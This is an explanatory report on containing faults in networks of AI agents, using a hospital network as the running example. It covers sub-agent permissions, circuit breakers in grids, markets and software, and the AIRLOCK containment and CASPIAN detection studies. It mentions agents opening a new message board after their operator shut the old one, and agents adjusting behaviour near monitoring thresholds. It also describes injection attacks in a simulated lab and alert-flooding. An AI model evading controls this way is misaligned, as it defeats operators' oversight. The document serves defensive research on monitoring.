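Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. They ran 260 combinations of model, structure and task set, and gave each group the same total computing budget as a single agent. "Independent" agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. "Centralised" agents reported to an orchestrator that checked their work, "decentralised" agents debated with one another,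 and "hybrid" agents had an orchestrator but also exchanged some messages directly.

| Structure | Error amplification | Extra reasoning steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 515% | 45.2% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 285% | 46.3% |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. Independent agents failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem that $n$ agents without effective review fail at most $n$ times as often as one. The groups in the main comparison had no more than four agents, so a ratio of 17 would be impossible.

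The figure isn't evidence that errors spread along links either, since the independent agents had no links to one another. They also had no reviewer to check their answers. A limit that cuts links between agents could increase errors if it also removes the reviewer.

How much error amplification affects the final result is uncertain. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant effect after controlling for other differences. A statistical model that used only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results on combinations that were not used to fit it. Adding all the coordination measures, including error amplification, raised this to 37.3%. Kim and colleagues also used one amplification figure per structure across all tasks, so their analysis can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of other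 differences between the structures.

The evidence that extra agents and links reduce efficiency is clearer. Hybrid groups had the most complicated pattern of links and needed about six times as many steps as a single agent, yet completed slightly fewer tasks. About 12% of their errors came from coordination failures, compared with 2% in centralised groups. Extrapolating from their results, Kim and colleagues estimate that a task that takes one agent about seven steps would take six agents 69 steps and ten agents 157.

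In a separate test with up to nine agents, groups built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, so a cap of seven would not have hurt their performance. But each agent's share of the fixed budget shrank as the group grew, so a group with a larger budget might benefit from more members. The test also didn't cover networks of hundreds of agents.

### What sub-agents inherit

Some agent software already limits delegation. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. By default, its sub-agents don't receive the tool for starting further agents, which in effect limits delegation to one level. This prevents agents from multiplying rapidly through successive levels, but it doesn't by itself limit how many sub-agents the main agent can start.

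The same sub-agents receive almost everything else. Cai and colleagues found that they get the main agent's instructions and chat history, and can fall back on its login details. Their tools include a web browser, the file system and a command line. A sub-agent might be able to use the command line to start another agent even though it lacks the tool for doing so, which makes the depth limit a useful default but not a firm barrier.

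A limit on connections can also fail when sub-agents inherit permissions. Suppose a buying agent can log in to the stock systems of 19 other hospitals and starts ten sub-agents to compare prices. If they all inherit its logins, the number of connections to those systems rises from 19 to 209. If each sub-agent instead receives a login only for the supplier it has to check, the task adds just ten connections.

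A sub-agent also keeps the information its parent had when the sub-agent was created. If the buying agent has read a false surplus figure and learns of the correction a minute later, its sub-agents may keep using the false figure. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn information, which each sub-agent would check before acting. They also propose a registry that would give each sub-agent only the permissions its role requires and stop a parent from passing on permissions it doesn't have. This registry would make a cap on links easier to enforce, because the operator could see what each new agent can reach.

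### What the limits cost

The most obvious drawback is lost capability, which varies greatly between tasks. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised groups scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research company filings and news in parallel. On Minecraft planning, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A strict cap would therefore greatly reduce performance on the first kind of work but might improve it on the second.

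Smaller groups also need more spare capacity. If agents share a failed agent's work equally, then by the earlier rule each agent needs spare capacity equal to about 2% of its normal load in a group of 50, but 25% in a group of five. Splitting 50 agents into ten groups of five therefore means either leaving much more capacity idle or running the risk that one failure may overload a whole group.

A cap on the number of agents can also encourage operators to divide a system only on paper. If no system may have more than 100 agents, the hospital network could become ten systems of two hospitals each. If all ten depended on the same stock service, its failure would still affect 1,000 agents. An operator could also combine ten agents' jobs in one agent, which would cut the count by 90% but allow a single failure to stop all ten jobs. To be effective, the cap has to cover all the agents that can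 affect one another, however their owners group them.

Counting agents is difficult even within one organisation, because many exist only briefly. An orchestrator that always has ten sub-agents running, each for five minutes, starts 2,880 a day. A cap of 100 agents running at once would allow this, but a cap of 100 agents started per day would stop the work within an hour.

The difficulty of counting agents across organisations depends on what rules they share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can count them from its own records. Where several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each can count its own agents but must rely on the others for the rest. On the open internet, there is no central authority to keep a count. A hospital that receives an offer from a supplier may not know whether it came from one agent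 or from an orchestrator with a hundred sub-agents.

The hospital can still limit how many outside agents may message its buying agent, how often they may do so, and which of their claims the buying agent may act on without a person's approval. These limits are more practical than a cap on the total number of agents because the hospital does not need to know how many agents the supplier has.

Limits on connection depend on the operator knowing which channels exist. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents had no links to one another in the design, yet about 1,200 of them shared a message board. To enforce a limit on links, an operator therefore has to measure the traffic between agents as well as check the design.

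## Disconnection in grids, markets and software

Limits on size and connection restrict a system even when nothing is wrong. The alternative, which engineers call decoupling, is to allow the links and cut them when a fault appears, so that the fault can't reach other components. A circuit breaker does this automatically, cutting or pausing a link when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. Power grids, stock markets and software have long relied on circuit breakers, and in all three they have sometimes made a failure worse.

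### Relays, load shedding and islands

A protective relay measures the electricity in a line, transformer or generator and opens a switch when the reading leaves a permitted range. This prevents damage to the equipment, but the range is based on what that equipment can withstand and does not account for what the rest of the grid needs at that moment.

Relays also carry out automatic load shedding. European grids run at 50 hertz (cycles per second), and the frequency falls when consumption exceeds generation. If the shortage is a share $x$ of the generators' rated capacity, the frequency at first falls by

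$$\frac{50x}{2H} \text{ hertz per second},$$

where $H$ is the inertia, the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply full rated power. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026), in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate*, give 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal on the day of their 2025 blackout. At 2.5 seconds, a 10% shortage lowers the frequency by one hertz per second. European grids start to disconnect customers at about 49 hertz, so the relays would have to act after one second.

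Controlled islanding splits a grid into parts that can each balance supply and demand. Suppose one region generates 6,000 megawatts and uses 5,000, while its neighbour generates 4,000 and uses 5,000. If operators cut the link between them, the neighbour must immediately shed a fifth of its load or black out entirely. If they instead move the boundary to put a 1,000-megawatt power station on the neighbour's side, both parts balance and nobody loses power.

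Separation can work even when it is unplanned. On 24 July 2021, Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of the European grid for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) records no major damage.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The failure began when three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees over a little more than half an hour. Each loss put more current on the remaining lines. The local utility's alarm software had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the situation was.

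Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected another important line in Ohio. The line had no short circuit, but its combination of low voltage and high current met the relay's criterion for one. The cascade then took about seven minutes. The US–Canadian task force concluded in 2004 that operators could have prevented the cascade by shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before that line was lost, about 2% of the load that eventually went dark.

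One large island, mostly in western New York, kept running because the output of its hydroelectric stations roughly matched its demand. Operators later used it to restart the surrounding grid.

Wang and colleagues compare the 2003 cascade to falling dominoes, because lines take time to overheat and operators have a chance to step in. They argue that grids with a lot of wind and solar power may fail more suddenly. Slow overloads still occur. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a sequence that started with a broken wire. Overloads built up a couple of minutes later, after generation dropped unexpectedly.

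### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage and attributes it to a combination of factors.

The voltage depended on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that voltage rises near equipment that produces reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A power line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded but can produce it when lightly loaded.

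In the half hour before the blackout, voltage and power in the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators reconnected ten lines, reduced exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Then, within a minute after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. These plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they now absorbed less, and the voltage rose further.

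The rest happened within half a minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

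The plants near Granada had been absorbing a large amount of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage on the rest of the grid. Each later disconnection raised it further.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how self-protection can drive such a cascade. Suppose ten plants are set to disconnect at 420, 422, 424 and so on up to 438 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2.5 kilovolts. When the voltage reaches 420, the first plant disconnects and raises it to 422.5, which disconnects the second, and so on until all ten have disconnected. If each disconnection added only 1.5 kilovolts, the voltage would stop at 421.5 and only the first plant would disconnect.

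Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main grid, and some plants could legally disconnect as soon as the voltage passed that level, which left little room for error. Others disconnected too early. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), citing the panel's report, notes that the main grid at Granada was at 417.9 kilovolts when the plants there disconnected. Relays often measured the voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it could be higher. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some relays also acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

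Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because it responded to falling frequency and the underlying problem was high voltage. It may even have done harm, because disconnecting customers could have reduced the load on the lines further and raised the voltage again, according to a Spanish government committee whose findings Modern Power Systems summarises.

The separation from France didn't protect Spain and Portugal as it had in 2021, because the fault was already on their side of the cut. The rest of Europe was barely affected.

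Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs the Spanish grid, maintains that its reactors operated correctly and that some power stations failed to control voltage as the rules required. The panel found that conventional power stations gave too little support, but it also counted the manual switching of reactors among the causes. About 42% of the reactor capacity was unconnected at 12:32, and staff didn't have time to switch it on. The panel recommends automating the switching. It also wants wind and solar plants to respond to voltage. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), they were already technically able to do so.

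There is less agreement about inertia. The panel's simulations indicate that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, four times as much inertia slowed the disturbance to 36% of its original speed. The real disturbance reached the French border in less than four seconds, so at the slower speed it would have taken up to about 11 seconds. Both results can be true, because slowing the collapse would not prevent it unless an automatic control acted in the extra seconds.

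Reconnection was difficult too. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain's grid as separate islands failed, and neighbouring areas had to supply those parts with power. Small solar installations made such islands unstable because operators could not see or control the installations' output. Operators did not fully restore Spain's transmission grid until about 4 a.m. the next day.

### The flash crash of 2010

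On 6 May 2010, the E-Mini, a widely traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traces much of the selling to one fund's automated program. The program aimed to sell 75,000 contracts at a pace of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. As high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster, even though buyers were not as plentiful as high volume normally suggests.

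At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange CME paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause came from a circuit breaker meant to act when automatic sell orders threaten to set one another off and push the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then recovered. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to enter new orders. The company has an interest in that explanation, but slides that the regulators presented that month also show the rebound starting from the pause (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

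The return of buyers is the more likely explanation for the recovery, because the original seller's program kept selling into the rising market after the pause, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Nobody can know whether the buyers would have returned without the pause. An advisory committee to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

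The pause covered futures but not individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, while other exchanges carried on. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said such differences between exchanges had made the disruption worse. A market-wide breaker already existed, but the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, just short of the breaker's 10% threshold.

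In June 2010 the SEC approved a uniform five-minute trading halt for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010)). Regulators later replaced it with price bands and lowered the thresholds for market-wide trading halts. The main US rules are now as follows.

| What the breaker measures | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 against the previous day's close | 7% fall | 15-minute halt in all shares |
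| S&P 500 against the previous day's close | 13% fall | Another 15-minute halt |
| S&P 500 against the previous day's close | 20% fall | Market closes for the day |
| A large company's share against its average price over five minutes | 5% either way, lasting 15 seconds | Five-minute pause in that share |

The 7% and 13% halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m., and the 5% band widens near the close.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

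China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% move in its index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening, then reached 7% within a minute or two after the halt. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

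Many people blamed what economists call the magnet effect. Traders sell early because they fear a halt will prevent them from selling later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Subrahmanyam described this mechanism in a 1994 theoretical paper, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result through a different mechanism. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their holdings during a halt, so they must do it beforehand, and prices become more volatile near the threshold.

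However, a market can reach a nearby threshold without any rush. If the index moves at random and its standard deviation over the rest of the day is $\sigma$, the chance that it touches a threshold $d$ below its current level is roughly

$$2\big(1 - \Phi(d/\sigma)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ at 2%, the chance is about 32% for China's gap of two percentage points and 0.3% for the American gap of six. The close spacing was therefore a design fault in itself. It doesn't explain why the second fall on 7 January took only a minute or two, though that could reflect bad news as well as a rush. The central bank had lowered the value of the yuan that morning.

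Evidence from individual shares is mixed. In 2003, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit, which matters more for panic selling. In 2007, Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then traded again.

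In March 2020 the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times, each time after a 7% fall. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the halts had calmed the market and saw no significant magnet effect, though the exchanges were assessing their own rule. Perhaps traders rush to trade when a halt could lock them in for the day, but have less reason to rush when they expect trading to resume within minutes.

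### The software circuit breaker

A program that sends a request to another service usually waits a few seconds for an answer. If the service has stopped, the waiting requests pile up and can bring down the program as well. Michael Nygard popularised a remedy in his book *Release It!* (2007), a software circuit breaker with three states:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker counts failures.
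- **Open:** the breaker refuses every request immediately.
- **Half-open:** after a waiting time, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

Suppose a hospital's agents send ten requests a second to a supplier's price service and wait up to two seconds for each answer. A circuit breaker blocks requests after five failures in a row. After 30 seconds it allows three trial requests, and it resumes normal traffic only if all three succeed. If the service stops completely, the breaker starts blocking about two and a half seconds later. Over the next 30 seconds it refuses about 300 requests, which saves the agents a combined ten minutes of waiting.

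The same setting works less well when only some requests fail. The table ignores the two-second wait.

| Requests failing | Average time until five fail in a row | Chance that all three trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 6 seconds | 13% |
| 20% | 6.5 minutes | 51% |

When a fifth of requests fail, the breaker takes more than six minutes to open. At the first trial, it has about a 50% chance of closing, even if nothing has improved. A breaker that measures the share of failures among the last 100 requests would detect the problem much sooner.

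### Retry storms and simultaneous reconnection

Programs often repeat a failed request, and the repeats can multiply. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts, one request can become 27 at the far end. Engineers use the term "retry storm" for repeated requests that keep a service overloaded.

Such a storm can outlast its cause. Suppose the hospitals' shared stock service can answer 800 requests a minute, and agents normally send it 700, trying each up to three times. A short fault creates a backlog, and the service then spends half its capacity on requests whose senders have already stopped waiting, which leaves only 400 useful answers a minute. The load settles at about 1,630 requests a minute, including repeats, and 43% of the original requests fail all three times, although the original demand is still below capacity. Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable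 Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). Agents can avoid it by waiting longer after each failure before trying again and by limiting repeats to, say, 10% of their requests.

Breakers stop a retry storm by refusing requests, but they can start another when they let requests through again. If 1,000 agents' breakers open together and all wait exactly 30 seconds, they will send 3,000 trial requests at once to a service that can answer 800 a minute. Most of the trials will fail, and the breakers will open together again. If each agent instead sends one trial at a random time within five minutes, the service will receive about 200 a minute.

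Amazon's cloud service in Virginia had trouble both reconnecting and disconnecting machines on 20 October 2025. According to the company's summary, after engineers repaired a database fault, the system that manages its physical servers tried to re-establish contact with a very large number of them. The attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue, until engineers restricted the incoming work. Later, automatic health checks failed on working machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The checks repeatedly removed these machines from service and returned them, so engineers switched off the automatic removal.

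### Which conditions carry over to AI agents

Cutting a link is most useful when each part can run alone, the trigger measures the right thing, the breakers are coordinated and someone has planned the reconnection. Networks of AI agents can meet some of these conditions, but other conditions need a different approach.

Grid operators can more easily tell whether each part can run alone, because they can add up the megawatts on either side of a cut. Agents have no single quantity that has to balance. A hospital could disconnect its agents from the other 19 for an hour and see whether medicine orders still go through, but an hour-long test would not reveal a dependency on something that happens once a week.

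The trigger carries over least well to networks of AI agents. Voltage, prices and unanswered requests can be measured within seconds, but a software breaker counts a false inventory figure as a success if it arrives on time and in the correct format. Breakers that count messages or spending can catch overload and endless loops, but recognising a false claim requires an independent source, such as a pharmacist's count of the shelf. Agents that know about a threshold may change their behaviour before they reach it, as traders might. They can also look for another channel, as OpenAI's agents did when they set up a new message board after the company took the old one offline.

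An organisation that controls all the breakers can coordinate them. Separate hospitals could repeat the exchanges' mistake of 2010, when trading slowed in one place and continued in others. Giving all 20 hospitals the same threshold wouldn't fully solve this, because they might all disconnect at once and lose the stock-sharing that could have covered a shortage.

Reconnection is harder for agents than for a grid. Grid operators can rejoin two islands once they have matched the islands' voltage, frequency and timing, but agents keep records and make commitments while they are apart. An isolated hospital may have used 200 vials that another hospital's agent still counts as available and has promised to a third hospital. Three successful trial messages would show that the link works, but the hospitals would still have to compare their stock records and outstanding orders before letting the agents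 act on one another's messages.

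## Isolating faulty agents while the rest keep working

Disconnecting a hospital from the network cuts off all 50 of its agents, even if only one is faulty. Selective isolation stops only the faulty agent, the agents that have used its output, and any pending actions based on that output.

Suppose that in a network of 1,000 agents, one buying agent reports a false stock figure and five others read it before anyone notices. If the operators cancel only the buying agent, the other five will still act on the false figure. Halting the whole network would also stop 994 agents that had nothing to do with the error. Selective isolation would stop only the six affected agents, but the operators would have to identify which agents had read the figure.

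### How AIRLOCK works

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds those agents from a record of what each has read. A supervising program on every host computer handles the agents' messages, tool calls and commands. The agents never have the passwords for the devices they control, so they must act through this program.

As in the registry that Cai and colleagues propose, a new agent gets only permissions that the administrator allows for its role and that its parent already has:

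$$\text{Scope}(\text{child}) \subseteq \text{Grant}(\text{child}) \cap \text{Scope}(\text{parent}).$$

Suppose the administrator lets buying agents order any medicine, but the orchestrator that starts a buying agent may order only antibiotics. The new agent may then order only antibiotics. This rule limits what a faulty agent can do itself, but it doesn't stop other agents from using its false output within their own permissions.

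To trace which agents a faulty output has affected, the supervising programs log each output and every agent that reads it. A central controller combines the logs into a graph, with an arrow from each output to the work that used it. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller follows the arrows forward and marks as tainted every agent that read it, every agent that read those agents' later output, and so on. It does not mark agents that read only an earlier, sound version.

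Sometimes an alert reports only a symptom, such as a strange order, and the controller must follow the arrows back to the source. In simulations, this method ranked the true source first among the suspects in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%. In 36 hardware tests, the controller started from its top suspect, which was always the symptom itself. Isolation succeeded in 27 tests and failed in the other nine, which used a workflow where the source had also misled agents on other branches.

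The controller then has two ways to respond. Full quarantine pauses every tainted agent and blocks its actions. The alternative is a minimum cut, the cheapest set of blocks that separates the tainted agents from the actions the operator has chosen to protect. The calculation counts a block only if it can take effect in time, which requires

$$t + \beta + L < d.$$

Here $t$ is the current time, $\beta$ is a planning allowance of 0.05 seconds, $L$ is the expected delay in applying the block (0.4 seconds in most tests) and $d$ is the earliest time the action could happen. With a 0.4-second delay, a block therefore doesn't count as stopping an order due in 0.3 seconds. If the available blocks are too slow, the controller holds everything leaving the tainted agents. It lifts these holds only after every host has confirmed its blocks and the controller has read the logs up to that point.

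### What the tests found

Zhan and colleagues ran 1,832 tests on a small network. In the main comparisons, they used scripted agents instead of language models so that every method faced identical faults. The table shows how AIRLOCK and the built-in controls of LangGraph and A2A, Google's system for communication between agents, performed when one agent produced a false or outdated output.

| Control | Runs with no faulty protected action after the alert | Sound work kept without redoing it (median) |
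|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| AIRLOCK, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| AIRLOCK, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. LangGraph's rerun eventually completed the valid work, but it also repeated 25 external actions, which in a hospital could be duplicate orders.

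There is weaker evidence that the minimum cut is better than full quarantine. When Zhan and colleagues compared matched runs, the cut kept an average of only 2.9 percentage points more work, which could be chance. When tainted agents kept starting new ones, the cut kept 100% of the work compared with 54% for full quarantine, but this result comes from ten pairs of runs on one workflow. In 1,860 pairs of simulations with spreading faults, the cut kept slightly less work than full quarantine. Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing. A simpler version that held tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agents also prevented every faulty action in the main tests and kept 94% of the work.

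In 24,266 simulated runs, no faulty protected action happened after the controller had confirmed containment. Another 161 runs used real language models in a smart building, where agents prepared rooms from a shared calendar. In the runs without containment, a false booking led to 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. Both versions of AIRLOCK reduced that number to zero. When the false booking reached the main planning agent, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the minimum cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

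Keeping an assistant available does not always help. In a separate smart-home test with a late alert, the minimum cut blocked the lamp commands but let the assistant give about 33 tainted answers per run, because the operators had protected only the devices. A hospital that protected medicine orders but not advice to nurses could have the same problem.

AIRLOCK's total running time was within 8.5% of A2A's. Passing a very small task between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds with AIRLOCK, compared with 7 to 50 with A2A, so the delay would matter most to agents that exchange many short messages.

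The system failed at a larger scale. In 21 of 22 stress tests with 63 agents, faulty actions occurred after the alert because the central record lagged 27 to 91 seconds behind events. However, the controller correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three hosts, about a hundredth of the hospital network.

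In their main comparisons, Zhan and colleagues also assume that an alert arrives and identifies the true source. AIRLOCK's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults involved agents exceeding their permissions or time limits. An agent can report a false stock figure without doing either. The researchers exclude agents that deliberately evade the controls. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of the problem, but their tests don't show that AIRLOCK would have contained it.

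### The race between spread and response

A fault that starts in one agent and doubles every two minutes reaches $2^{t/2}$ agents after $t$ minutes, or 32 agents after 10 minutes and 512 after 18. Cutting the response time from 18 minutes to 10 therefore leaves one-sixteenth as many faulty agents.

Suppose the operators cut all links between hospitals at minute 10, but agents within each hospital can still mislead one another. The result depends on where the 32 faulty agents are.

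| Hospitals with a faulty agent at minute 10 | Most agents the fault can reach after the cut |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,000 |

The cut protects the other 950 agents if the fault is still inside one hospital. If the fault has reached all 20, the cut doesn't delay the failure. Each hospital then has one or two faulty agents, and at the same rate of doubling all 50 would be faulty about ten minutes later, which is about when the whole network would have failed without the cut. The hospitals have also lost the ability to share stock. In practice the spread would slow as healthy agents became scarce, but the limits in the table would be the same.

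Selective isolation can stop the 32 agents wherever they are if the record is up to date. With a lag of 91 seconds, the record would list 32 faulty agents when there were already about 54. Isolating the 32 would leave 22, and the number of faulty agents would return to 32 in about a minute. The hospitals could combine the two methods by holding all messages between hospitals until the record catches up, then isolating the tainted agents and releasing the rest.

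### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Most of the delay in isolating faulty agents may come before the alarm, since each agent can behave plausibly while an error spreads among them. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that monitors messages, shared memory, tools and how agents carry out tasks. For each pair of agents, the detector estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what the other does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts.

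These estimates form a matrix of influence. The detector tracks its two largest singular values, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence, and the gap between them,

$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}.$$

It gives a preliminary warning when influence grows and the gap shrinks. In the tests, healthy groups kept a wide gap even when busy, while attacks narrowed it by 59% to 85%. A sudden change in the pattern can raise the alarm at once if the fault has a strong enough path to spread. A gradual change must persist for about $1/g$ turns before it can raise the alarm, which is four turns if $g$ is 0.25.

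The detector caught 79% of attacks, and 74% within five turns, with its threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs. When it monitored only messages, it caught 61%. Monitoring the other channels therefore helps, but the operator needs access to them.

The detector named the correct origin in 73% to 86% of cascades, depending on the software and the test set. If AIRLOCK relied on it and the two rates can be multiplied, isolation would start from the right agent in about 58% to 68% of attacks. These figures need independent confirmation. For one framework, the comparison with rival detectors gives a detection rate of 84%, while the detailed results give at most 76%. Venkatesh and colleagues also didn't test attackers who adapt to avoid detection.

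The best threshold depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a missed fault. Suppose the hospitals run 1,000 sound tasks a day and, on average, one that starts a cascade. A false alarm costs one hour of staff time and a missed cascade costs 500. If $F$ is the false alarm rate and $D$ the detection rate, the expected daily cost in hours is

$$1{,}000F + 500(1 - D).$$

The middle row uses CASPIAN's overall rates, and the other two rows are invented.

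| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Hours lost to false alarms | Expected hours lost to misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 10 | 225 | 235 |
| 5% | 79% | 50 | 105 | 155 |
| 20% | 88% | 200 | 60 | 260 |

The middle setting is best here. The strictest setting would be best if each miss lost less than about 167 hours, and the most sensitive setting would be best if each miss lost more than about 1,670 hours. Selective isolation also changes which setting is best, because it reduces the time lost to a false alarm. If each false alarm lost only six minutes, the most sensitive setting would have the lowest total, at 80 hours.

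The calculation doesn't include the effect of repeated false alarms on staff. The middle setting produces about 63 false alarms for every cascade it detects. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that people who supervise AI tools often suffer from alert fatigue, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding them with misleading information.

An attacker could also trigger an alarm to disable a service. Suppose someone sends an obviously false stock figure to the buying agents of all 20 hospitals. If the controller quarantines every agent that received it, automated medicine buying stops at all 20 hospitals, even if every agent rejected the figure. AIRLOCK may be vulnerable to this attack because, by default, it treats everything an agent received as something the agent used. In a trial with three coding assistants, three pieces of outdated text led AIRLOCK to mark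 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as tainted.

The hospitals could limit how many agents the controller may isolate before a pharmacist confirms the alarm. Waiting for confirmation would slow the response to a real cascade, so they might let the controller isolate agents automatically within one hospital but require approval to do so across all 20. They could also test their rules against someone trying to exploit them. *Open Challenges* describes earlier research that developed rules for prioritising alerts by testing them in simulation against an attacker who adapts to them.

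### "Vaccinating" agents

Agents that are harder to mislead would slow the spread and give a controller more time. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tried to achieve this by giving agents, before they started work, a false memory of refusing a malicious request. In an "active" version, the agents also remembered warning the others. The remembered request was different from the attack in the test.

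The test simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents. After the agents began a normal research task, one received an instruction designed to cause an explosion. Peigné and colleagues ran 180 simulations for each defence, divided equally among five models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87.2% |
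| Instruction to resist and stop the spread | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

The active vaccine prevented 24 more explosions than no defence, but only four more than the better of the ordinary instructions, and that small lead may be due to chance. The attack also never started with the laboratory manager or with the agent that controlled the robot, so the results don't cover a fault that starts in the manager. The manager is a hub, and a hub is usually the most dangerous place for a fault.

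Peigné and colleagues tested whether the defences made agents less cooperative by giving them harmless but unusual requests in 5,400 trials and counting how often they complied. The defences tended to reduce cooperation, though the trade-off appeared only for some models. In the hospital example, a buying agent might refuse an unusual but genuine request to swap medicines during a shortage.

All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results differed widely. GPT-4o mini prevented the explosion in half of its simulations without a defence, half with the passive vaccine and 86% with the active vaccine. Two other models prevented every explosion with either instruction. Newer models might need less protection, or protection might reduce their cooperation less.

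*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the name "multi-agent security tax" for a general trade-off between security and performance. A later test of six models, *Architecture Matters for Multi Agent Security*, found no correlation between the two, and found that the safest arrangement of agents in one setting was the riskiest in another. These results don't directly contradict Peigné and colleagues, since doing well on a benchmark is different from accepting unusual requests. But they suggest that the hospitals should measure the trade-off in their own system.

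If vaccination increased the doubling time from two minutes to four, a fault would reach about six agents by minute 10 instead of 32. But the hospitals couldn't vaccinate everything that sends them messages. *Cowpox* (2025) points out that defenders may be unable to modify some agents in a system. A supplier's agents would be one example. According to *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), a vaccine that protects an agent's reasoning doesn't work against attacks through its tools.

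### Links that isolation can miss

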